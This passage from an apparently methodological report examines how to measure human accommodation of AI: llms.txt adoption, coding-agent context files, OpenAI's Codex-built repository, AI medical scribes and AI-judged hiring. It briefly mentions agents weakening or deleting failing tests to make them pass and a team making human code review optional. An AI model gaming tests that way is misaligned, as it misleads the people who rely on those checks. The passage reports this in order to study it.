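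Websites offer a much larger sample. In September 2024, the programmer Jeremy Howard proposed that sites publish a file called llms.txt at a standard address. It has a title, a short summary and a list of the site's most important pages, ideally with a note about each. Howard designed the file as an accommodation for language models, which he said can take in only a limited amount of text at once and have trouble with the code of ordinary web pages. The file does not control access to the site, and no AI company has to read it.

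The largest study of the files' contents is Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026). Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web, took a random sample of more than 5 million hosts (such as www.example.com) that its crawler had recently reached successfully, and looked for the file on each. Of the llms.txt addresses it tried, 11.72% returned text. After adding files from other sources, including a longer version called llms-full.txt, and removing empty ones, it had 584,107 files to analyze.

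Other estimates vary widely. Common Crawl cites the Web Almanac, an annual survey of the web, and the search-marketing firm Sistrix, which found the file on fewer than one website in 20,000. Linehan (2026), in *We Analyzed 137K Sites*, found it on 28% of sites that use the analytics service of her employer, the marketing-software company Ahrefs. Counts between these two come from Originality.ai and ProGEO.ai (reported in the trade publication PPC Land, 2026), Rankability and SE Ranking (reported in *llms.txt Adoption in 2025*, 2026), and Thunderbit (reported in *llms.txt Adoption in 2026*, Searchless, 2026).

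| Who counted | Which sites | Share with the file |
|---|---|---|
| Sistrix | All websites | Under 0.005% |
| Rankability | The 1,000 most-visited sites, June 2025 | 0% |
| Originality.ai | More than 3 million sites, May 2026 | About 1% |
| Web Almanac | Its own sample, 2025 | About 2% |
| Thunderbit | 10,000 leading domains, May 2026 | 5.86% |
| ProGEO.ai | Fortune 500 companies, March 2026 | 7.4% |
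| SE Ranking | Nearly 300,000 domains | 10.13% |
| Common Crawl | Random sample of hosts it could reach, July 2026 | 11.72% |
| Linehan | 137,210 Ahrefs customers' domains, May 2026 | 28% |

Most of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of sites. A count of all websites includes huge numbers of abandoned ones. Common Crawl left out hosts that its crawler had trouble reaching, and Ahrefs's customers care about search rankings enough to pay for software. Linehan herself calls 28% an upper bound. A researcher should choose the population that matches the question. Someone who wants to know whether large institutions are adapting would learn more from the Fortune 500 figure than from millions of small sites.

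The counts also come from different dates, but comparing them is not a reliable way to measure growth. Much of the nearly sixfold difference between the Web Almanac's 2% for 2025 and Common Crawl's 11.72% for 2026 could come from differences between the samples. The Originality.ai tracker is better evidence of growth because it monitors the same large collection of sites. Its count rose from 4,088 files in June 2025 to 36,120 in May 2026.

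### What counts as a valid file

When a program asks for a web page, the server replies with a code that indicates success or failure. The simplest way to count llms.txt files is to count successes. Common Crawl got a success code from 22.32% of the llms.txt addresses it tried, but only 52.5% of those replies contained text:

0.2232 × 0.525 ≈ 0.117, or 11.7%.

Most of the rest were ordinary web pages, which some sites send for any address they don't recognize. Others were copies of robots.txt, a much older file that site owners use to ask crawlers to stay away from parts of a site. A researcher who counted every success code as adoption would have reported nearly twice the adoption rate.

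Common Crawl's full report on the study, *What is actually inside llms.txt*, also shows that Common Crawl deliberately tried 27,394 hosts already known to have an llms.txt file. Including these hosts could have raised the 11.72% rate by at most about half a percentage point. The rate could also be too low, because some replies labeled as web pages may have contained proper files.

Checking a file's structure is of limited help. About half of the files had the full structure in Howard's proposal, but only a third had a note on any link, and 22.56% had no links. GoDaddy puts llms.txt files on unused domains that are for sale. These files are advertisements, and nearly all of them had no links, but all 14,711 had the required title and summary and would pass an automated check for both.

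Keyword searches can match unrelated text. When Common Crawl looked for gambling spam, its first search terms matched appointment slots, a football manager named Slot and Frederiksborg Slot, a castle in Denmark. Better terms cut the estimated share of files containing such spam from 2.02% to 0.96%. Finding these mistakes requires the tedious work of reading a random sample of matches.

Even a well-made file may not accurately reflect what its owner decided. The llms.txt file of the fitness company ProForm listed Common Crawl's crawler as blocked, but the site's robots.txt file, which governs access, allowed it. A researcher who coded the company's policy from llms.txt would have wrongly recorded the crawler as blocked.

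### When software makes the change

Common Crawl found that 68.27% of the files came from templates. It identified some by a line naming the program that generated them. To find the rest, it removed everything specific to a site, such as its title, links and numbers, and looked for files whose remaining text was identical. Wix, a website builder, accounted for 41.34% of all the files, and two of its templates produced 177,964 files. Most of the other templated files came from add-ons that website owners install to improve their search rankings.

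A bakery with a Wix site may therefore have an llms.txt file even if nobody there has heard of one. A researcher who recorded each file as an organization's decision to adapt to AI would count a decision by Wix's product managers as decisions by 241,448 separate organizations.

Applying the untemplated share to Common Crawl's adoption rate gives a rough idea of how many sites wrote their own file:

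11.72% × (1 − 0.6827) ≈ 3.7%.

This number is approximate. It leaves out site owners who chose to switch on the feature that created their templated file, and it includes files that took almost no thought. At least 1.43% of all the files had traces of a chatbot, most often an unfilled placeholder such as "[Insert company name]".

Templated files should still be included, because a decision by Wix can change a large part of the web, just as the banks' decision about magnetic ink changed every check. But a researcher should count it as one decision with wide reach and find out what the vendor was trying to do. Nearly 45% of all files mention the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI agents to use other software, and almost all of those mentions come from a line that Wix inserts. The line directs agents to a service they can call instead of reading the site's pages. That may spare a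 model from struggling with web pages, but it also lets agents use the site in new ways, so the line probably counts as mixed under the coding rule.

Vendors' defaults could also affect the study of company reports. Cao and colleagues note that a jump in machine readability usually comes from a technology upgrade. If many companies upgraded to the same filing software, some may have started tagging tables without considering hedge funds' programs. Defaults are less likely to be the whole explanation because machine readability is linked to earlier growth in machine downloads. A researcher who knew which software each company used could still check whether readability jumped for all of a vendor's customers at once or mainly for those with many machine readers.

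### Publication, reading and effect

The number of files published is a poor guide to how many are read. Linehan checked request records for about 38,000 sites with a valid file and found that 97% of the files received no requests in May 2026. The finding covers only that month, though some later accounts say that nobody ever requested these files. The remaining files, on about 1,100 sites, received roughly 22,000 requests. AI companies' crawlers, assistants and agents made 4,273 of them, or about one for every nine files published. Tools that check websites for search-engine problems made slightly more, and nearly half of those requests came from Ahrefs's own tools.

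Even these figures overstate how often programs read the files, because a program can fetch a file and ignore it. Researchers also add to the count, with about 12% of requests coming from tools built to study, catalog or grade llms.txt files and sites' readiness for AI. Two months later, Common Crawl requested the file from nearly 5 million addresses for a study. Anyone who counted requests that July without excluding researchers would have seen an apparent surge in machine reading.

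The 97% figure is strong evidence against using the number of files to measure whether models' limits are changing the web. A file that no machine reads doesn't compensate for any of those limits, so it is at most an attempted accommodation. Publication is still some evidence of how people respond to AI, because it shows that some site owners and software vendors will prepare for machine readers before they have any reason to think machines are reading. But publishing a file usually takes very little effort, and the reason may have nothing to do with models. For example, an owner might add the file just to improve a result in Lighthouse, Google's tool for testing websites. Google's Chrome team added a check for the file to Lighthouse days after Google published a guide for website owners stating that its AI search features don't need the file.

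The file may be more useful to coding tools that read technical documentation. Among AI programs, OpenAI's training crawler requested the files most often, followed by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. John Mueller of Google described llms.txt as a "temporary crutch, perhaps to save some tokens" for such tools. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes, and users often pay by the token. PPC Land notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish the file for their own developer documentation. An average across all websites could hide a real accommodation in developer documentation.

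An llms.txt file has an effect if it changes what a model does. According to Stan Ventures' *New Study Finds LLMs.txt Has No Clear Impact on AI Citations*, SE Ranking compared about 300,000 domains and found no connection between having the file and how often AI systems cited the site. This is useful evidence for site owners who hoped to appear in more chatbot answers, but it doesn't settle whether the file helps a coding agent find the right page of a manual. To test that, a software company could add the file to a randomly chosen half of its manuals, tell agents where to find it, and compare how often they complete the same kinds of tasks and how many tokens they use.

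A better study of llms.txt could use the design of the work on company reports. Researchers would count the AI agents that visited each site before it had the file, then test whether the most-visited sites published one sooner. Files that Wix creates automatically would be a check, much as human downloads were for Cao and colleagues. If Wix gives sites the file regardless of traffic, agents' earlier visits should not predict which Wix sites have one. If visits predict publication only where owners wrote the file themselves, that would be much better evidence that people were responding to machine readers.

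## Measuring software projects arranged for coding agents

Software is the easiest place to look for accommodations because programmers already keep the records a researcher needs, while an insurance office that redesigns a form rarely documents the change in such detail. Most teams store their code in a repository, which holds the files and their complete history. Every saved change, called a commit, includes the date, the author, the exact lines changed and usually a short message about the purpose. Teams often discuss a change in a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can comment on before anyone merges it. Anyone can read all of this for millions of public projects on the website GitHub.

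The records leave out private code and most conversations, and they don't reliably show whether a person or an agent made a change. Some coding tools add a line to the commit message naming the agent, but others don't, and some projects forbid it, so two teams that use agents equally can leave very different records. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026), a census of popular GitHub projects, found that 7.5% of the projects with rules about commit messages prohibited crediting AI in them.

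### What teams write for agents

A coding agent usually starts each session with no memory of the project. To make up for that, many teams add a context file, a text file of standing instructions, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the coding tool loads each time. A typical file lists the main folders, gives the command that runs the tests and adds a few rules, such as which parts of the program may use which others.

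In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 context files from 1,925 repositories where agents had already contributed code. The median length ranged from about 336 words for AGENTS.md files to 535 for GitHub Copilot files. They also labeled the contents of 332 Claude Code files by hand. Three-quarters covered testing, 70% covered details such as code style, and 68% described the program's architecture. Only 14.5% discussed security, and the same share discussed performance.

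Teams keep editing these files. Between 59% and 67% of them, depending on the tool, had more than one commit. A typical commit to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while the median deletion was under 15 words for every tool, so the files tend to grow. Growth could mean that teams keep running into new limits, or that they neglect to remove old instructions.

*Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight mechanisms for configuring an agent, including context files, skills (reusable instructions for a particular kind of task) and subagents (specialized agents to which the main agent can delegate work). About 9% of established projects (2,923 of 32,564) used at least one mechanism. Context files were the most common and often the only one. Most projects that had skills or subagents had just one or two.

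The largest collection comes from the University of Mons in Belgium. For *GHAgentFiles*, Cardoen, Mens and Decan searched 165,281 repositories and extracted 142,294 file histories from 27,717 of them, up to July 1, 2026. About half of the histories (72,100) are of context files. Most of the rest are of skill files, which became common only after November 2025. The dataset includes every version of each file with its author, date and type of change, so a researcher can compare a team's instructions before and after any event.

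To check their search, the three researchers each read a random sample of 666 files and judged whether each file was meant for an agent. None of them answered "no" for any file, but all three answered "maybe" for 15.9% of the files, because a file with an agent's name on it might also serve another purpose, such as guiding human contributors.

As with llms.txt, adoption rates depend heavily on which projects a researcher samples. About 16% of the repositories in the Mons search had a context file at some point. In October 2026, Zarzycki found one in the main folder of 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active projects, and of 59.6% of the 89 most popular. In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 repositories that had received pull requests from agents. They found instruction files in 66.2% of the more popular half and 50.2%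 of the less popular half, so a large minority of these projects had no such file.

### Copies, templates and rules that nobody follows

Counting files exaggerates how much teams have written. Zarzycki found 2,388 projects with both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md, and in 1,540 of them the CLAUDE.md just pointed to the other file. Claude Code did not read AGENTS.md until September 2026, so the extra file made up for a missing product feature rather than unreliable behavior by the model. Separately maintained files can also diverge. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections on the same subject and found that 16.1% gave divergent guidance. In the location-tracking app Dawarich, for example, AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md name different programs for checking the format of JavaScript code.

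Software writes some of the instructions. In Zarzycki's census, 15.8% of projects had instructions that matched the signature of a command that generates a context file. About a third had some trace of a generator, another tool, text shared with other projects, or an agent's involvement in creating the file. Generated text can still be an accommodation. Next.js, a toolkit for building websites, inserts a warning that its programming interfaces may differ from those in the model's training data. The warning is good evidence of an accommodation because it addresses a specific limit, outdated knowledge. But it appears in 44 projects because of one decision by the makers of Next.js, as with Wix's templates and llms.txt.

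A written rule also doesn't prove that the project changed. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) checked context files from 3,346 projects against the code itself. The files accurately described where code was located, with real errors in only an estimated 2.2% of 41,090 references to files and folders, compared with 3.5% in the same projects' README files, which are written for people. Rules about which parts of a program may use which others were much less reliable. Of 184 such rules, the existing code already broke 33 (18%) on the day they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. A researcher who counted each rule as a reorganization would therefore include some changes that teams intended but never made.

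### Looking for the failure behind an instruction

The first question in the four-question coding rule is which limit a change makes up for, and context files seldom contain the answer. Zarzycki used language models to label individual statements and found that 74% of instructions gave no reason. Only 10.8% of projects with a context file cited an incident or other evidence for any instruction. These labels call for some caution because when Zarzycki labeled 60 statements by hand, he and the models agreed on the general subject about half the time or less, depending on the measure. They agreed on more than 80% when separating rules from descriptions.

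In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) studied why developers change rule files. They examined changes to these files in 83 projects that used AI code editors, and surveyed 99 developers who had experience with such files. In the survey, 78% said that correcting AI errors was one reason they modified rules. But the researchers classified only 32 of 511 actual changes (6.3%) as corrections, based on the text, the commit message and the other files changed at the same time.

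Cai and colleagues suggest, perhaps correctly, that developers remember frustrating errors better than routine updates. The two figures also measure different things, since the survey counts people and the coding counts changes. A developer who made 20 changes, one of them after an AI error, would truthfully select "correction" in the survey but add 19 other changes to the mined data. Commit messages may also omit the error that prompted a new rule, so the rule looks like an ordinary addition.

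The definition of a limit matters just as much. The researchers put another 134 changes in a category called context enrichment, in which developers wrote down background knowledge that the AI lacked. Many of these would count as accommodations, just like a note recording that a local garage dates its invoices a month late. Including them all would give

(32 + 134) / 511 ≈ 32%.

The same changes therefore support an estimate of 6% or 32%, depending on whether missing background knowledge counts as a limit. Neither figure applies to software in general, because half of the 83 projects had a single developer and 60% had fewer than 50 commits.

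### OpenAI's project for Codex

Teams can change much more than context files. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), which OpenAI published that February, describes in detail an internal product that a team designed around Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. After five months, the product had about a million lines of code. Agents wrote all of it, including the tests and documentation. Three engineers directed the work at first, and the team later grew to seven. Lopopolo writes that the repository is "optimized first for Codex's legibility", meaning that the first priority is making it easy for Codex to read.

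The account is useful for measurement because it explains why the team made each change. The table sorts the main changes using the four-question rule.

| Change | Reason given | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers move knowledge from chats, outside documents and people's heads into the repository | Codex can't use information it can't see | Mixed |
| The team replaces one long AGENTS.md with about 100 lines that point to other files | The long file crowded out the task and became outdated | Accommodation |
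| Automatic checks enforce rigid layers in the code from early on | Agents work best with strict boundaries and predictable structure | Mixed |
| The team favors "boring" technology and rewrites parts of some public libraries | Agents handle stable, familiar and visible code better | Mixed |
| Engineers spend every Friday cleaning up code | Codex copies poor patterns already in the repository | Accommodation |
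| Codex can run the product, operate it in a browser and search its logs | People could not test changes fast enough | Capability use |
| Human review of pull requests becomes optional | Agents produce changes faster than people can check them | Capability use |

An agent can't see a decision that the team made on Slack, so the team moves that knowledge into files. This also helps people, since, as Lopopolo points out, an engineer who joined three months later wouldn't know about the decision either. If agents could search every chat and document, the team would probably still write down its major decisions but might stop recording some of the smaller ones.

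Each area of the product is divided into layers, from basic data types up to the user interface. Code can depend on other code only in a fixed order along those layers, and automatic checks reject anything else. Large human teams use similar structures, so the layers might well remain useful even with a better model. Lopopolo writes that teams usually postpone this kind of architecture until they have hundreds of engineers, so adopting it earlier is closer to an accommodation of the agents' limitations.

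The Friday cleanup is the clearest case. It took one day a week, or an estimated 20% of each engineer's time, which would be 0.6 full-time engineers on a team of three and 1.4 on a team of seven. The team then wrote its preferences into the repository as "golden principles" and had agents look for violations and propose fixes. People can review most of these fixes in under a minute. The accommodation still exists, but agents now do most of the work, so a researcher who measured only staff hours would conclude that it had almost disappeared.

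Optional human review does not count as an accommodation because it addresses limited human attention, not a limitation of the AI system. But it may matter more to a forecast of disempowerment than anything else in the table, since people gave up a routine check on what enters the product. The team also accepts code that doesn't match human stylistic preferences, provided it is correct, maintainable and legible to future agents. Counting only accommodations would miss the change in who reviews the work, so researchers should record changes in human control separately.

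This is OpenAI's account of its own product, and the company has a commercial interest in showing that Codex can build software. It estimates that the work took a tenth of the time that writing the code by hand would have taken, but the estimate isn't based on a comparison project. Lopopolo cautions that the agents' performance depends on this repository's structure and tools, and that the team doesn't know how the design will hold up over years.

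The project started from an empty repository, so the engineers had no existing way of working to dismantle. The evidence of change comes from comparing the project with how they would normally have built a product, which nobody observed. They had also decided in advance that no person would write any code. When Codex failed at a task, an ordinary team could have written the difficult part by hand, but this team had to change the agent's surroundings until it succeeded. Researchers can therefore use the project to identify types of accommodation to look for elsewhere, but it probably has more of them than an ordinary project would.

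### Whether context files help agents

If a context file makes up for an agent's limits, agents should do better with it. The main test of this is *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), which used 138 programming tasks built from real changes to 12 projects whose developers had written context files. Four coding agents attempted each task with the developers' file, with a model-generated file, and with no file, and automated tests checked their code. The researchers also ran 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an established benchmark whose projects had no developer-written files, to compare generated files with none.

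Neither kind of file made a statistically significant difference to the success rate. Developers' files raised it by an average of 2.4%, and generated files lowered it by 2% on the new tasks and 0.5% on the benchmark. Generated files increased the cost of running the agents by 20% to 23%, and developers' files by up to 19%. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) summarizes this experiment as showing that context files tend to reduce success, but the current version of the experiment's own paper doesn't support such a strong conclusion.

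The context files affected the agents' behavior. Agents used the package manager uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. With the files, they also ran more tests and searched more files, which accounts for much of the extra cost. But descriptions of the project's layout did not help agents reach the relevant code in fewer steps. An agent can usually find a folder by looking, so a list of folders may make up for a limit that the agent no longer has.

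An earlier experiment had more encouraging results. In January 2026, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, had Codex recreate 124 small pull requests from 10 repositories, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median time fell from 98.57 to 70.34 seconds:

(98.57 − 70.34) / 98.57 ≈ 28.6%.

The median number of output tokens fell by 16.6%, but the study did not test whether the code was correct. The researchers checked only 50 of the results, to make sure the agent had made a serious attempt.

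The two experiments' results are partly compatible because they measured different things. Lulla and colleagues measured time and tokens, while Gloaguen and colleagues measured success and total cost in dollars. An agent can write less and still cost as much if it reads more. In the January experiment, the median amount of input was slightly higher when the file was present, but the difference was not statistically significant.

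The two studies' findings on effort still conflict. Gloaguen and colleagues found that developers' context files made Codex take more steps and do more reasoning, even though the model was closely related to the one in the January study. Differences in tasks and files may explain this. Lulla and colleagues allowed no more than 100 changed lines per task and kept only repositories whose AGENTS.md covered conventions, architecture and a project description. Gloaguen and colleagues allowed much larger changes, and some of their context files were only a few dozen words long. The agent may also have finished sooner in January because it checked its work less, which the study could not detect. The studies covered only 10 and 12 repositories, so a few unusual projects could have affected either result.

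Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tried to resolve the disagreement with 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex on tasks from three repositories. Claude Code succeeded on 53.3% of runs without context and 55.6% with the full file, while Codex's success rate fell from 58.8% to 56.9%. Khatri suggests that the earlier experiments had different results because one used Codex and the other used Claude, but Gloaguen and colleagues had tested both. His experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. By his calculation, a design with 17 tasks would detect even a 30-point difference only 57% of the time.

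The most useful result for measuring accommodations comes from a warning in the AGENTS.md of a project called opshin that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it, and the average attempt was about ten minutes shorter with the file. This comparison covers only five tasks, Khatri thought of it after seeing the data, and Codex showed no similar gain. Still, it suggests that one instruction can prevent a specific waste of time without changing the overall success rate.

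Success rates can also fail to measure what a team wanted from the file. Automated tests usually check whether a program works, so an agent can pass them while using the wrong package manager or ignoring the team's naming rules. Cai and colleagues checked 160 rule changes against the projects' files and found that average compliance rose from 49% over the five commits before a change to 72% afterward. The study had no comparison group, so this doesn't prove that the rules caused the improvement. Developers may have fixed the code themselves in the same commit that changed the rule.

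### Which counts to trust

A context file is weak evidence of accommodation, because it shows only that someone, or some software, prepared the project for an agent. The number of words or instructions isn't much better evidence, because a long file may consist of generated descriptions that don't help the agent. Even a rule that sounds like a response to an agent's failure may have another origin. Zarzycki found that 4.9% of the files with rules about writing tests prohibited weakening a test to make it pass. A team might have added that rule after catching an agent doing this, copied it from another project, or given junior programmers the same advice for years.

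An instruction tied to a specific failure is much better evidence. Suppose an agent deletes a failing test, and a reviewer objects in the pull request and the next day adds a rule against deleting tests. The record shows the limitation, the date and often which agent was involved. A researcher can also remove the rule in an experiment and count how often the agent deletes tests.

The available data give only a rough idea of how common such instructions are. Multiplying Zarzycki's share of projects with a context file by the share of those that cite an incident or evidence gives

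0.263 × 0.108 ≈ 0.028.

About 3% of popular projects would therefore have at least one instruction supported by evidence, compared with 26% that have a file. The 3% could be too low, because most instructions are written without a reason even when a failure prompted them. It could also be too high, because the incident might have been a server outage unrelated to an agent.

A better estimate would start from a random sample of instructions instead of files. For each one, a researcher would find the commit that introduced it, exclude text from generators, and search earlier pull requests for a failure. Two coders would then apply the four questions. Checking the project's guide for human contributors would also help, since the same instruction may have been there before the team used agents.

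Even a sound count of instructions leaves out most of the work people do to accommodate coding agents. Adding a line to AGENTS.md takes a minute, while OpenAI's engineers spent a fifth of their week cleaning up code written by Codex. A researcher might be able to see from commits that the cleanup happened, but would need time records or interviews to learn how long it took.

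## Observing how people change what they say when a model is listening or judging

Changes in what people say around a model can be harder to trace than instructions saved in a context file. When a doctor says "your left knee" aloud because software is listening, the only trace may be the words "left knee" in a medical note, which doesn't record why the doctor said them. To find these changes, researchers have to ask people about them, watch people work, or run experiments in which only some people deal with a model.

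Most of the evidence about speech comes from ambient scribes, software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note for the clinician to correct and sign.

### Saying what the microphone misses

The AI scribes that researchers have studied work from sound alone, so their draft notes leave out anything a patient shows but doesn't say. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) studied how 17 family doctors in the Toronto area dealt with this between September and November 2024. They shadowed five of the doctors at work for up to four hours each, had the other 12 walk them through a typical visit on screen, and then interviewed all 17.

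Fourteen of the doctors described AI scribes omitting information that nobody had said aloud. Patients often point and say that it hurts "here". One doctor coaches them to say where "here" is, "because the microphone doesn't understand". Another names the place for them, as the "medial left knee", and jokes that patients find this a little crazy. Scribes also miss things that the doctor and patient both already know. One patient with metastatic cancer talked with her doctor about weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure. Both knew about the cancer and left it unsaid, and the draft note did not mention it.

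Fourteen doctors described the limit, but Huang and colleagues don't report how many doctors changed how they speak. They report that most of the doctors leaned toward keeping their natural style with patients, even though this made the notes less precise and left more to correct afterward. Those doctors accommodate the model mainly by correcting its notes. A few instead worked clinical terms into the conversation, which sometimes sounded awkward. The same doctor might do both in one visit, so a study that labeled each doctor as "adapts" or "doesn't adapt" would miss much of what happened.

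Adaptation seems more common in a later study, *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, in January and February 2026, all of whom used the same commercial scribe, Abridge. They count 18 of the 30 as adapting how they communicate so that the scribe captures more, and 10 as saying aloud what would otherwise be nonverbal, such as which arm has the rash. One clinician announced each step of a rectal exam. Another spoke standard findings such as "lungs are clear" while examining the patient. Others ended the visit by going through the plan for each problem aloud.

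The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. If a doctor speaks naturally for 15 minutes but once says "left knee" for the scribe's benefit, Huang would describe the doctor's style as natural, while Guo would count the doctor as having adapted. Experience may also explain some of the difference, since twelve of the Toronto doctors had used a scribe for less than six months, while most of the Irvine clinicians had each used one in more than 50 visits. People may learn to narrate after correcting the same omission many times, but neither study followed anyone long enough to test this.

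Some of the changes in Irvine had nothing to do with the software's inability to see. One clinician said that unless the doctor states that tests are meant to confirm a diagnosis, the draft presents the diagnosis as confirmed. The software makes this error even though the microphone picks up the whole conversation. A researcher should record this limit separately from the missing gestures, because a better language model might fix it and still miss the gestures. Huang and colleagues expect the limits of audio to outlast transcription errors. Scribes with cameras or access to patients' charts will test that prediction.

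*The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (Cresswell, Rose and colleagues, 2026) adds direct observation from a 2025 pilot in general practices and hospital clinics in the English Midlands. A general practitioner described making each step clear "as if there was a ghost in the room" and becoming "a bit more robotic". In a hospital clinic, an observer noted that a clinician spoke to the scribe and the patient "somewhat mechanically at times". These were different clinicians, so the observer's note does not confirm the general practitioner's account, but it shows that an outsider can also notice such a change.

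The researchers interviewed 45 people, but these included managers, secretaries and vendors, so the study gives no usable rate of adaptation among clinicians. They also watched 29 consultations over 16 hours. They visited three of the four sites both before and during the pilot, which is the right design for measuring a change in speech, but they took general notes and did not count particular kinds of remark.

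Physicians were already adjusting what they said for AI scribes in spring 2024, when Shah, Crowell and colleagues interviewed 22 of them at Stanford for *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* (2025). One found describing the exam out loud "a little bit awkward" and hoped for a scribe that would not require it. Another spoke a one-line introduction before entering the room so that the draft would use the right pronouns. Clinicians in three countries, using several products, have now described similar adjustments. This is good evidence that the adjustments are real, but it doesn't show how often they happen.

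### What patients gain and lose

Ten of the 17 Toronto doctors said that speaking for the scribe also helped patients understand their care. One doctor who used to bend a patient's knee and say "huh" now explains what the movement shows. Some doctors spoke more slowly and in more detail than the note required, and some said that a closing summary for the scribe helped the patient too. These are the doctors' own impressions, since Huang and colleagues did not interview patients or test what they understood.

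Other clinicians found that what was useful to say for the note differed from what was useful to say to the patient. One Toronto doctor felt awkward listing aloud the signs of disease a patient didn't have, which matter to the next clinician who reads the note but not to the patient. In the English pilot, some clinicians thought reasoning aloud was good practice, while others found that it disrupted the conversation. Guo and colleagues warn that clinicians who use more medical jargon to improve the draft may confuse patients, especially those who speak limited English.

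Doctors also leave some thoughts unsaid while the scribe is recording because the patient would hear them. One doctor told a patient that a lump needed further investigation, and only later wrote in the note that the mass was large, fixed to the chest and concerning. The scribe clearly changed when the doctor wrote those words down, but it may not have changed what the patient heard. A doctor without a scribe might have typed the same words silently during the visit and said no more to the patient. To find out whether patients now hear less, a researcher would need to compare what doctors say with what they write, both with and without a scribe.

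By the four-question rule, saying aloud where a patient is pointing is an accommodation. Doctors do it because the software gets no images of the visit, it takes a few seconds, and they would presumably stop if the scribe could register the gesture. Narrated exams and closing summaries are mixed cases. A Toronto doctor pointed out that clinicians often talk patients through a pelvic exam anyway to make them comfortable, and some who began summarizing for the scribe might continue for the patient's benefit.

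Scribes also change visits in ways that don't make up for any limitation of the AI. Ten of the Toronto doctors said they could listen more actively because they no longer had to type, which is capability use. Seven described patients who seemed to hold back or who asked them to switch the scribe off. Those patients were reacting to being recorded by a third party, and a scribe that never made a mistake might worry them just as much. One doctor at a rural walk-in clinic spent two to five minutes explaining the scribe to each new patient, in visits of 10 to 15 minutes. The explanation is needed for consent, so it would still take that time if the drafts were perfect.

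### Whom the interviews leave out

All these samples are small, and most participants chose to take part. Fourteen of the 17 Toronto doctors were at least somewhat satisfied with their scribe. The Irvine team invited 99 of the 163 clinicians who had used the tool there, nearly all of them heavy users, and 30 agreed to an interview. Clinicians in the English study described themselves as confident with technology. Shah and colleagues did better by including five physicians who rarely used the scribe and two who had left the pilot, but don't report whether those seven spoke any differently.

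The studies are missing clinicians who gave up their scribes, which could bias the results in either direction. The studies understate the burden if these clinicians stopped because they hated talking to a microphone, but overstate how readily clinicians adapt if they stopped because they never learned to talk to it and got poor notes.

The fieldwork is also aging. Huang and colleagues published in November 2026 but collected their data two years earlier, and the six products the doctors used may have improved since. The Irvine interviews are much more recent but cover one product at one institution.

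The count also depends on how the subject comes up. The Irvine interviews were mainly about why clinicians edit drafts, and speech came up as a way to reduce the editing. The researchers cite 18 clinicians on this, but some of the other 12 may do the same thing without having mentioned it, so the interviews don't establish that 60% of scribe users change how they speak. In Toronto, two researchers separately coded half of the data and reached a kappa of 0.83, which is high. But they were coding what the doctors described and what the researchers noted, so their agreement can't correct a doctor's mistaken memory.

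Small habits are easy to forget, like the repairs that Collins described. A clinician who has said "on the right" for a year may no longer remember that the habit began with the scribe. An observer might notice it, but would be there for only a few hours, and the clinician would know that someone was watching.

### Performing for an AI judge

Clinicians who use an AI scribe see its draft note after each visit and can learn what it missed. But job applicants assessed by an AI system seldom find out why they failed, so they have to guess what the system scores highly.

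Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, tested how people respond to AI assessment in 12 studies with 13,342 participants. In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college. The researchers told them, at random, that either an AI or a person would assess their approach to a task, then asked how they would approach it. On a seven-point scale, people who expected an AI rated their approach as more analytical (6.00, against 5.59 for those who expected a person) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). The difference in analytical ratings is 0.44 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect.

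In a later study with higher stakes, 1,789 participants ranked eight qualities, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. Some expected an algorithm to use the ranking to decide who joined a research pool, and the others expected a person to do so. The ranks of the four analytical qualities add up to 10 if they take the top places, 26 if they take the bottom places, and 18 if neither kind is favored. The median total was 18 for people who expected a human assessor and 16 for those who expected an algorithm. Moving one analytical quality up two places would account for that difference, so people made their self-descriptions slightly more analytical for the algorithm but did not invent new ones.

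It is important to compare AI assessment with human assessment, because people present themselves differently to any judge. In another of the studies, people who expected no assessment rated their approach at 5.42, those who expected a human assessor at 5.60, and those who expected an AI at 5.85. A researcher who compared only the first and last groups would attribute the whole difference to AI:

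5.85 − 5.42 = 0.43.

But a human assessor also raised the score, by 0.18, which leaves 0.25 for AI in particular.

Goergen and colleagues also asked whether such shifts could change who gets a job. They calculated that if an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of participants would get through under AI assessment but not under human assessment. However, the cutoff is hypothetical, and the scores come from answers that people gave at least four days apart, so some would have crossed the cutoff even with the same assessor both times.

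The effect held up when the team repeated the first experiment four times with different wording and settings, and ranged from 0.22 to 0.72 standard deviations. Their evidence from Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers, was weaker because they could not guarantee random assignment. Applicants there for an event-planning job described themselves as slightly more analytical if the posting said that an AI would assess them (4.41 against 4.02). Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, did use random assignment in real hiring, with more than 3,000 job applicants assigned to different interview formats.

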